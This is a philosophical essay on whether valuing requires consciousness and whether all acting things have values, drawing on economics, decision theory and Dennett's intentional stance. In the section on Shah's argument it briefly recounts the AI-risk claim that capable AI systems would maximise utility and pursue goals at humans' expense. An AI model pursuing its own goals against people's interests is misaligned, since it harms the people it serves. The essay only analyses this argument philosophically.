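# Whether having values requires consciousness, and whether everything that acts has values

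## The two claims and the ideas they depend on

People attribute values to very different things. A person values honesty, a dog seems to care whether its owner comes home, investors say that a company values growth, and researchers have begun to measure the values of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Philosophers disagree about whether all of these have values in the same sense, and much of the disagreement concerns consciousness. Some hold that only a being with experiences can value anything. Others think that anything that acts has values, because it pursues some outcomes rather than others, and what it pursues is what it values.

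### The two claims

The *consciousness requirement* is the claim that only things with experience have values. Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there presumably is for a dog and is not for a cup. The requirement concerns the capacity for experience, since a person in dreamless sleep still values their friends. It also applies to the whole being rather than to each of its attitudes, so someone can accept it and still think that conscious beings have values they have never been aware of. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers mentions a similar view about desire, on which only a conscious being can have desires, including unconscious ones, and adds that it needs some contestable assumptions about the mind.

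The *action claim* is that whatever acts has values. Its scope depends on what counts as acting. In the broad sense, a thing acts if its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it tends to reach or keep a certain result even when circumstances change. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) contrasts a ball, which travels wherever someone pushes it and does not come back, with a thirsty animal, which will go a long way to find water. In a narrower sense, only beings that form intentions act, so the claim covers far fewer things and is easier to accept.

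In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Andréa Morris (2025) states a version of the action claim: "with or without subjective experience, an agent's demonstrated priorities are its values". Demonstrated priorities are the outcomes that an agent's actions favour across a variety of contexts. Morris's version is narrower than the unrestricted action claim in two ways. First, it is limited to "alignment purposes", meaning the work of making AI systems behave in keeping with human interests, so it is partly a proposal about what people doing that work should attend to. Second, it excludes simple feedback loops such as thermostats, because they do not generate goals and rank them as conditions change, as autonomous systems do.

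Some AI researchers already write as if the action claim were true, without defending it. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a set of tests for the values of AI agents, uses lists of values such as security, achievement and privacy. It defines excitement as "to be stimulated and to have a good time", which describes a person more naturally than a program.

The two claims are consistent, but together they entail that whatever acts has experience. Someone who believes that, such as a philosopher who thinks even bacteria have some slight feeling, can hold both. If anything acts without experience, the claims cannot both be true, because the action claim implies that it has values and the consciousness requirement implies that it has none.

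Both claims can also be false, and Heylighen's position comes close to an example. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves going. On this account, even a single cell, whose membrane lets in food and keeps out toxins, has a primitive value system. Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", because nothing in how they work is directed at keeping themselves in existence. If cells have no experiences, some things have values without being conscious. And if a language model acts when it answers a user, some things act without having values, or at least inherent ones.

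The disagreement also turns up outside academic philosophy. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (part 1)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats agency and values as more fundamental than consciousness. In the discussion below it, a commenter objects that an algorithm has no goals in any real sense and only appears to have them to a conscious observer who interprets it. One of the essay's defenders replies that an intelligent agent without experience has values in the sense that one can expect it to steer the world in certain ways.

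### Having values and mattering

Having values differs from being valuable. A painting can be worth millions without valuing anything, and a hermit can prize solitude even if nobody values him. Having values also differs from having moral standing, which is mattering morally in one's own right and for one's own sake. On the standard view, as Chalmers describes it, humans and dogs have moral standing and cups do not. Neither of the two claims is about moral standing, and a philosopher can grant that a thing has values while denying that it matters morally. These notions are easy to confuse because most of the beings we worry about care about something themselves.

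Whether a being has wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly *for* it, is a further question. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that certain AI agents could have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, starts from a strong opposing intuition that a life without any consciousness is never good or bad for the one who lives it. Someone who shares this intuition could still think that a being without consciousness has values.

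### Goals, preferences, desires and values

Writers use the word *value* for anything from a thermostat's set temperature to a lifelong commitment. We can distinguish four notions of value, each of which requires more of whatever has the value than the one before.

A system has a *goal*, in the weakest sense, if its behaviour is goal-directed. A heating system that holds a room at 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it there.

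A *preference* involves ranking at least two options. Someone who always takes a mango when offered both mangoes and peaches prefers mangoes to peaches. The heating system does not compare options, although an observer could describe it as preferring 20 degrees to 19.

A *desire* is a state of mind that usually comes with several tendencies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she will typically make herself a cup. If she can't have one right away, she will feel the urge to make one, find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is essential to desire. According to the most widely held theory, it is the disposition to act, and according to one rival, it is the disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure.

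On many accounts, to *value* something is to regard it over time as worth caring about. A witness who values honesty may badly want to lie in court and still regard honesty as worth caring about.

Distinguishing these notions resolves some apparent disputes. If one person says a thermostat has values, meaning only that it has a goal, and another denies it, meaning only that it cares about nothing, they need not disagree. Other disputes remain because the two sides disagree about whether having a goal or a ranking could ever be enough for caring.

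Heylighen departs from the order above by defining values as "systematic preferences", criteria by which options consistently come out as better or worse. This puts values on the level of preference. Heylighen grants that even a language model has values of a sort by this definition, though it lacks an inherent drive behind them. Human goals require more in this account, because a goal is a destination that someone consciously selects for scoring high on the values they already have, so a bacterium has values but has never selected a goal.

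### Consciousness, sentience, affect and valence

Chalmers lists several kinds of phenomenal consciousness: sensory experience, such as seeing and hearing; affective experience, such as pleasure, pain and sorrow; and the experiences of thinking and of acting. All of these differ from the ability to report on one's own mental states. The philosopher Ned Block introduced the term *access consciousness* for information that is available to a system for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour. A machine might conceivably have access consciousness without having any experience.

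Writers use *sentience* to mean consciousness in general, the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering, and sometimes, as Chalmers points out, mere responsiveness to things like light and touch. The most important sense in this debate is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In this sense, a creature whose only experience was an occasional, neutral impression of brightness would be conscious but not sentient.

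*Affect* covers emotions, moods and bodily states such as pain and hunger. *Valence* is the positive or negative character of an affective state. Fear, boredom and grief are very different, but all have negative valence, while joy and relief have positive valence. Many writers define these words in terms of experience. Heylighen, for instance, defines valence as the subjective experience of positive or negative value. Such a definition rules out unconscious emotions in advance, but whether they exist is partly a matter for experiment. It is safer to leave open whether an affective state is conscious, and to say "conscious affect" when that is what is meant.

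### Two ways in which valuing might imply experience

Suppose an animal guards something, returns to it after every interruption and gives up food to stay near it. Many people would conclude that the animal values the thing and feels something about it. The idea that valuing behaviour implies experience can be read in two ways, which support very different arguments.

On the constitutive reading, valuing consists partly in experience, so nothing could value an object without some capacity to feel, just as nobody could be a widow without having had a spouse. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defends a constitutive view of desire. He proposes that to desire that something be the case is to feel pleasure at an imagined situation in which it is so, or displeasure at one in which it is not, or to be disposed to have such feelings. On this account, a being that cannot feel pleasure or displeasure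 has no desires, however it behaves. Smithies opposes the view that desire is a disposition to act in ways you believe will bring about the desired thing. His account supports a conclusion about values only if valuing something requires desires or similar feelings.

On the evidential reading, the behaviour is a sign of experience, as smoke is a sign of fire. Fire is not part of smoke, and smoke can occur without it. Likewise, the animal's guarding may make it likely that the animal feels something, even if valuing could in principle occur without feeling.

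On the evidential reading, experience merely tends to accompany valuing, so an observer can first establish from behaviour that a creature values something and then infer that it probably has experiences. If experience is part of valuing, as on the constitutive reading, the observer needs some reason to think that the creature has experiences before being sure that its behaviour is valuing. Only the constitutive reading implies that having values requires consciousness, since the evidential reading is compatible with things that have values and no experience.

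### The test cases

Six cases, four real and two imaginary, pull the notions apart.

- A thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. It has a goal in the weakest sense, and hardly anyone thinks that it has experiences.
- A bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, until it is on course for better conditions. Unlike the thermostat, it is alive and has to keep itself going.
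- A corporation pursues profit or market share through the decisions of its members. The members have experiences, but it is doubtful that the corporation has any of its own.
- A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, usually towards a goal that a user has set. Philosophers disagree about whether such agents have beliefs and desires, and about whether any of them could be conscious.
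- A zombie is an imagined being that functions exactly like a conscious creature but has no experiences.
- A Vulcan is an imagined being that is conscious and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or displeasure.

Zombies have more than one definition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* describes a zombie as physically identical to a human being but not conscious. Philosophers use this version to argue against physicalism, the view that consciousness is physical. Many physicalists deny that such a zombie is possible, but accept that a functional duplicate of a person might lack experience. The functional duplicate is enough for a dispute about values. It does everything a person does, including giving speeches about what matters to it, but is conscious of nothing. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires of a kind, but is inclined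 to think that they have no moral standing.

Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, describes Vulcans as conscious but without affect or valence of any sort. They are named after the *Star Trek* characters, though Mr Spock would not qualify because he has half-human emotions. Chalmers, who introduced the idea, does not suppose that Vulcans behave just like people. A Vulcan will not eat good food for enjoyment or show anger, but it may still aim to advance science, judge that aim to be important, and work towards it for years. No known human is a Vulcan. Chalmers cites Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

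A Vulcan meets the requirement of consciousness but would fail a stricter requirement of sentience. Chalmers considers the Vulcan's devotion to science "a sort of valuing", but on Smithies's theory, a Vulcan does not even want science to advance.

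## Whether every action reveals a preference

The simplest argument for the action claim starts from choice. Anything that acts could have done something else, or nothing, and doing one thing rather than another looks like preferring it. If a thing values what it consistently prefers, then everything that acts has values, whether or not it feels anything.

One can dispute the last step, since people often prefer things without thinking they are worth caring about. But the argument may fail earlier, at the step from doing something to preferring it. Economists have examined that step closely because they want to know what people prefer but can mostly see only what people do.

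### Reading preferences off choices

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of *revealed preference* in the 1930s and 1940s. As Sen (1977) describes it in *Rational Fools*, if you choose x and reject y, you have "revealed" a preference for x over y. Your utility is then just a set of numbers, higher for the options you prefer. Earlier economists had treated preference as a state of mind that explains choice. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, choice comes first in revealed preference theory, and a preference ordering is only a formal representation of it.

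The theory has some content, because choices can fail to fit any ranking. Someone who chooses by a ranking and picks the mango from a bowl with a mango, a peach and a plum will still pick the mango when the plum is gone. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the general condition that removing options a person did not choose must not change what they choose. If someone always picks exactly one option from a finite set, a ranking fits their choices if and only if those choices meet this condition.

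Sensible people can make choices that don't fit a single ranking. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then applies a complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on stars and price, and the rule favours A over B but C over A. Given all three, the traveller crosses out C and takes A. Given only A and C, the traveller takes C. The traveller is clearly acting for reasons, but no single ranking of the hotels fits both choices. So even by the economists' definition, acting does not guarantee a preference ordering.

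Catching such inconsistencies in daily life is hard. Someone who eats a mango on Monday and a peach on Tuesday may be inconsistent, but may instead have changed their tastes or like variety. Sen guessed that in a poll of economists, some would say the theory was impossible to refute, some that it was refutable but so far unrefuted, and some that it was obviously false.

### Mises on action

In *Human Action*, the Austrian School economist Ludwig von Mises makes the stronger claim that every action agrees perfectly with the actor's scale of values, because the scale is only a tool for interpreting the action. On this view even the fruit eater cannot be inconsistent, because they had one scale on Monday and another on Tuesday.

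This looks circular, since desires are supposed to explain actions and the actions are the only evidence for the desires. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, replies in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that desires and ends distinguish human action from the motion of the bodies physicists study. On his view, once we know that something is an action, we know that some desire lies behind it, and we can look at the action to find out which.

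I think Rothbard's answer works, but only for behaviour that we already know to be action. We can usually take that for granted with other people. With a bacterium or a computer program, the dispute is about whether there is a desire behind its behaviour, so we cannot assume that it acts in Rothbard's sense and then deduce that it has desires.

Mises's definition of action is also too narrow to support the broad claim that everything that acts has values. In *Acting Man*, a chapter reprinted by Mises Daily, he defines action as conscious, purposeful behaviour and contrasts it with reflexes. Someone acts only if they feel some uneasiness, imagine a more satisfactory state, and expect that they can help bring it about. Doing nothing counts as action if one could have interfered, but a newborn baby does not yet act. In *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, he equates human action with conscious action.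 He may have meant deliberate rather than phenomenally conscious, but felt uneasiness sounds like an experience. If it is one, a philosophical zombie never acts in his sense, and his argument doesn't support the idea that things without experience have values.

Mises also grants that people have preferences they never act on. A man may prefer sunshine to rain even though he can't change the weather. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that scales of value do not exist apart from behaviour.

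### Commitment, habit and error

Sen objects that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one, and that there are other ways to learn what people prefer, such as asking them. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his argument depends on distinguishing self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If the sight of a beggar upsets you and you give money to feel better, you act from sympathy. If you give because you think you ought to, even though you expect to be worse off, you act from commitment. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen writes that someone with no use for distinctions between their interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices "must be a bit of a fool", and complains that economists represent all four with one ordering.

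Commitment is a problem for economists who equate preference with welfare. It is much less of a problem for the action claim, which is about what people value, and this may differ from what is good for them. A witness who tells the truth even though doing so harms them greatly reveals that they value honesty.

Habit and error are more serious problems for the idea that every action reveals a preference. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and chooses candidate A because that file is on top, without opening either one. An observer would wrongly conclude that this person thinks A is the better candidate. In a more extreme example, a person has clear desires but, because of some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always does what satisfies those desires least. This person's choices are consistent, so a ranking fits them,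 but the ranking is the reverse of what the person wants.

A defender of the action claim could reply that the first person does reveal a preference for the top file. But that reply redescribes the options after we have seen the choice, and if we may always do that, we can find a preference behind any action.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A famous theorem can make it seem that mathematics has already settled the matter. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles that give each possible outcome some probability. They assumed that an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

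- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

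They proved that we can then assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose I prefer mangoes to peaches and peaches to nothing. We can assign 1 to getting a mango and 0 to getting nothing. If I am indifferent between a peach and a 60 per cent chance of a mango, the peach gets 0.6. I would therefore rather have the peach than a coin flip for a mango, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

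The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who violates them can lose things they value for no gain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. They end up with the apple they started with and less money.

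The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem assumes that an agent has preferences, so it cannot show that everything that acts has them. The utilities are only a compact way of writing those preferences down. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put no limit on what an outcome may be, so it can be a piece of fruit or the entire history of the universe.

### How to fit a utility function to anything

If outcomes are whole histories, we can find a utility function for any behaviour at all. The construction takes four steps.

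1. Describe the thing's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives its next act for every possible history up to that point.
2. Give a complete history the number 1 if every act in it is the one the policy prescribes.
3. Give every other history the number 0.
4. Compare the policy with the alternatives. Whatever happens in the world, a thing that follows the policy ends up with a history worth 1. A thing that departs from it ends up with 0. No alternative has a higher expected utility.

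A creature that lies on the ground and twitches left, left and then right has produced one of eight possible sequences, since it could twitch either way at each of three moments. If we score that sequence 1 and the other seven 0, the creature has done as well as possible. If its twitches depend on a light that is on or off at each moment, there are 64 possible histories, because each of the eight patterns of light can be combined with any of the eight sequences of twitches. The creature would produce one sequence for each pattern, so eight histories get a 1.

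The number must be assigned to the whole history. If the creature got a point for each correct twitch, it might score more by stopping to find food, because it would then live to twitch for longer. If a single wrong move reduces the total to 0, it never has a reason to stop.

It is even easier to fit a utility function to a rock. The rock's policy is to lie still unless something pushes it and to roll when something does. Histories in which it does this get a utility of 1, so the rock maximises its expected utility. A rock has no options and so seems not to act, but the construction works anyway, so a successful fit cannot distinguish things that act from things that don't.

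*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar construction for another purpose, to show that in principle some reward would lead an AI system to behave as its user intends. The paper's example is a reward given every few steps if and only if the system's history so far is in the set of acceptable histories.

### Shah's argument

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the construction against a common argument about the dangers of AI. According to that argument, very capable AI systems will avoid the kind of loss that the fruit trader suffers, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals, possibly at our expense. As Grace (2021) reconstructs Shah's reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. So from the fact that something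 maximises a utility function, we cannot infer anything about how it will behave, including whether it will be goal-directed.

Even the fruit trader's circle of trades need not be a mistake. Grace compares it to someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. They end up where they began with less money, but they wanted to spend some time in Paris and then go home.

Shah was writing about AI risk, but his argument also applies to the action claim. The twitching creature has a utility function, but it doesn't adjust its behavior to bring about any result. If we hold its leg, it doesn't try to get around us as a thirsty animal tries to get around a fence. Saying that it values its exact sequence of twitches only redescribes the twitching.

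### Three replies

One reply is to restrict what the utility numbers may depend on. If utility depends only on which fruit a person holds, no numbers fit the circular trader, since an apple would have to be worth more than itself. So restricting utility to the state of the world at a moment gives the theorem some force. But it also rules out things that people value. A mountaineer wants to climb the mountain and wouldn't be satisfied by taking a helicopter to the summit. People are also never in the same state twice, because they are older and remember more, so we must decide which differences to ignore. And if we allow complete indifference, every behaviour is still optimal for a creature that values all outcomes equally. We can make sensible decisions about these restrictions, but they depend on what we think a creature could plausibly care about, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

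Another reply is that the utility function must be simple. A chess program's moves make sense if we suppose that it is trying to win, which is much shorter to state than a list of its moves. For the twitching creature, we have to know all the twitches before we can write the function down, and the function adds nothing to the list. This seems to me the better of the two replies, because it means we should attribute values only when doing so helps us predict behaviour, and the construction never helps us do that.

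Grace instead replies that coherence depends on the preferences a creature actually has, so a creature can look coherent from the outside without being coherent. Suppose a shopping assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership whose extra classes you can't attend. These choices are coherent under some utility function over histories. But if the assistant actually has preferences for better memberships and for saving you money, and weighs them inconsistently, then both it and the people who built it have a reason to change how it chooses.

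Grace uses two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show how identical behaviour can conceal different preferences. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once its passengers settle the argument. Similarly, pressure towards coherence can change what an incoherent creature does later. Grace guesses that this pressure usually makes creatures more goal-directed. For example, a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some exact sequence of trades.

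It is unclear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, a creature can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, cares about the loss, and can change its preferences. Grace acknowledges that humans often fail to become coherent. For the action claim, though, the main limitation is that the pressure works only on things that already have preferences. Grace's reply answers Shah well on how AI systems are likely to develop, but it assumes that preferences are something inside a creature beyond its behaviour. A defender of the action claim who accepts that reply has to say what that something is.

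### A goal and its opposite

Even when something plainly pursues a goal, its behaviour may not be enough to tell us which goal. If Ana loses every game of chess, she may want to win but play badly, or she may be losing skilfully on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

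Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. They show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. If we reverse the reward function in any explanation, and replace the planner with one that reverses whatever reward function it is given, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation needs hardly any extra code. In Ana's case, a planner that picks the best moves for losing plays the same moves as one that picks the worst moves for winning.

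Other unhelpful explanations are simpler still. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with an agent that wants nothing. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, much like the function for the twitching creature. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these are among the simplest explanations of any behaviour, given a reasonable programming language. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations we find sensible are more complicated because they must include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

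Preferring the simplest description of behaviour may rule out a strange taste for particular twitches, but on its own it would also favour the view that human beings want nothing. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we did not learn these from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*.

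### What the action claim needs

If acting only means behaving in a way that fits a utility function, the action claim applies even to rocks, so it needs a different account of acting. Goal-directedness is a good candidate, since neither the rock nor the twitching creature has it. Morris's version of the claim is narrower still and excludes even thermostats.

But Ana is still a problem for Morris's version. If her demonstrated priorities are the outcomes her actions favour, then she values losing, however much she practises and however upset she is afterwards. We would normally say that she values winning and fails at it. To allow for that, a defender of the action claim needs a way to tell when an agent has failed to get what it values. The test might be how well different ascriptions predict behaviour, what mechanism produces the behaviour, or what evolution or a designer made that mechanism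 for. None of these tests refers to experience, so the defender can use any of them and still apply the claim to things that feel nothing. A defender of the consciousness requirement will suggest instead that Ana wants to win because losing feels bad to her.

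## Ascribing values because they predict behaviour

We cannot tell from Ana's results alone whether she wants to win at chess, but we also know that she takes lessons, asks stronger players where she went wrong, and sulks after every defeat. We would expect all of this if she wants to win and plays badly, and on that assumption we can guess what she will do if someone offers her a book on endgames. If we suppose instead that she wants to lose, we need a separate explanation for each of these facts.

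According to *interpretationism*, facts like these settle what she wants, because a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, defenders of the action claim can make it more careful by saying that a thing values whatever we have to suppose it is pursuing to predict what it will do across a wide range of situations. They then don't have to find a value behind every movement.

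### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguishes between when it is legitimate to describe a machine in mental terms and when it is useful. The description is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it.

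McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. He thinks these ascriptions are legitimate, though he admits he says so partly to provoke. They are hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them.

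Mental descriptions become more useful as systems get more complicated. The upstairs of McCarthy's house was once too hot because a valve was stuck. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't. A mistaken belief could also have caused the problem. The upstairs thermostat might have believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold, but neither had made a mistake. From the upstairs temperature alone, we might conclude that the system was aiming for a hot house. The mental description lets us say that it was aiming for something else and failed, as we wanted to say about Ana.

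McCarthy judges a whole set of beliefs and goals at once rather than defining belief by a list of behaviours. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as new information comes in, and the system should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as we can, so a stone gets none. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat, so complexity is not the test. His later essay *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and the stone to zero. We would hardly need numbers if we only counted single things, but a theory of numbers still has to include the number one.

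### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives interpretationism its best-known form in *True Believers* (1981). He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, so we don't need to open an alarm clock to know when it will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

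Dennett's use of the word "ought" openly brings in the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need to tell a goal from its opposite. We start by ascribing familiar desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and we ascribe a strange or harmful desire only if we have a special explanation of how it arose. We should assume that Ana wants to win unless we have such an explanation, for example that someone has bribed her to lose.

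Dennett's main claim is that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He considers an obvious counterexample, the lectern in his lecture room. We could explain why it stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so they don't improve our predictions. The utility function for the twitching creature has the same defect.

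We have slightly more reason to ascribe beliefs and goals to a thermostat than to a lectern. If we connected the thermostat's mechanism to a water tank, the state we called a belief about temperature would become a belief about the water level, so very little about the thermostat makes its goal a goal about warmth. Dennett imagines improving it bit by bit, giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat. He thinks that there is no point in this process at which real belief begins, and that people differ from thermostats in degree, although the difference is enormous.

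### Are the patterns real?

This might seem to make desires depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. It would be odd if we had no beliefs or desires from their point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They might still not see that he could have placed the order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. We are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

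In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, we can always describe a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, we can give a shorter description by describing the bars and listing the exceptions.

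Dennett gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. To predict its next move from the rule alone, an observer would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If the observer realised that the cells were playing chess, they could just look for a good move, which would take far less work but might sometimes give the wrong prediction.

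Real patterns can also conflict. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both make good predictions in the long run and treat their failures as noise, but they disagree about some important cases, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs and desires. If he is right, there may sometimes be no fact about which of two sets of values a person has. This is hard to accept because people often seem to discover what they valued all along.

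Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of mental states, and proposes a stricter test. A physical system properly exhibits a pattern only if a short computer program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This would rule out the claim that a rock plays chess. We could pair the rock's states with the moves of a game, but the translating program would have to contain the moves, so it would not be short.

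### Why the view does not require consciousness

To apply the intentional stance, we need to know what situation a system is in, what it does, and how well our predictions turn out. We don't need to know whether it feels anything. The consequence is clearest for a zombie:

1. A system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour.
2. A zombie and its conscious twin behave in the same way in every situation.
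3. So the same beliefs and desires best predict both of them.
4. So the zombie has the same beliefs and desires as its twin.

If valuing something is also a disposition to behave in certain ways, the zombie has the same values. It will keep its promises even when that puts it at a disadvantage, apologise when it breaks one, and think less of people who don't keep theirs.

Dennett would not put the point this way, because he denies that zombies make sense. In his view, nothing could function exactly like us and lack consciousness. But premise 1 doesn't depend on that denial, so someone who thinks zombies are possible can accept the premise, and then has to accept the conclusion.

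On McCarthy's view, too, a machine can have a goal without having whatever else minds have, because he ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He refuses to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities at all". He includes consciousness among the qualities we might ascribe, but he explains self-consciousness as having beliefs about oneself. A machine could have such beliefs without having subjective experience.

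Some of the desires on Dennett's list seem to involve experience. People want to avoid pain, and it is hard to see how a zombie could avoid pain if it never has any. An interpretationist could say that the zombie wants to avoid damage, or a state that plays the same role as pain. This predicts its behaviour just as well, but it attributes a different desire. A person who takes an aspirin usually wants to stop hurting. So the zombie may not share all of its twin's desires, even if it has desires.

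### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal with a certain amount of skill. The more this improves on giving every option the same probability, the higher the system's score.

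To predict behaviour from a goal, we need a model of how something with that goal would behave. A model that always makes the best choice would be too strict, since clumsy agents have goals too. So for each level of success that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Such a model assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its skill. The score uses whichever of these models predicts best. In slightly simplified notation:

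MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the way the system behaves, U is the utility function for the goal, and m is one of the models based on U. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is what it does, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over the decisions, and E averages over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so a model does well if it gives a high probability to what the system does.

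Suppose a mouse is standing between two squares, one of which has cheese on it. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes to it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best model also assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going to the cheese, and 0.2 to it going the other way. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61. Weighted by how often the mouse goes each way, they average −0.50. Blind guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between the two results, 0.19.

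If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty and averages 0, so the score is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

### What the score leaves out

A system scores 0 for a goal that it cannot affect. This seems right for goal-directedness, because nothing can steer towards a result it has no influence on. But Mises's man who prefers sunshine to rain would score 0 for sunshine, however much he longs for it. The measure detects what a system pursues, so it misses the many things that people value but can't pursue.

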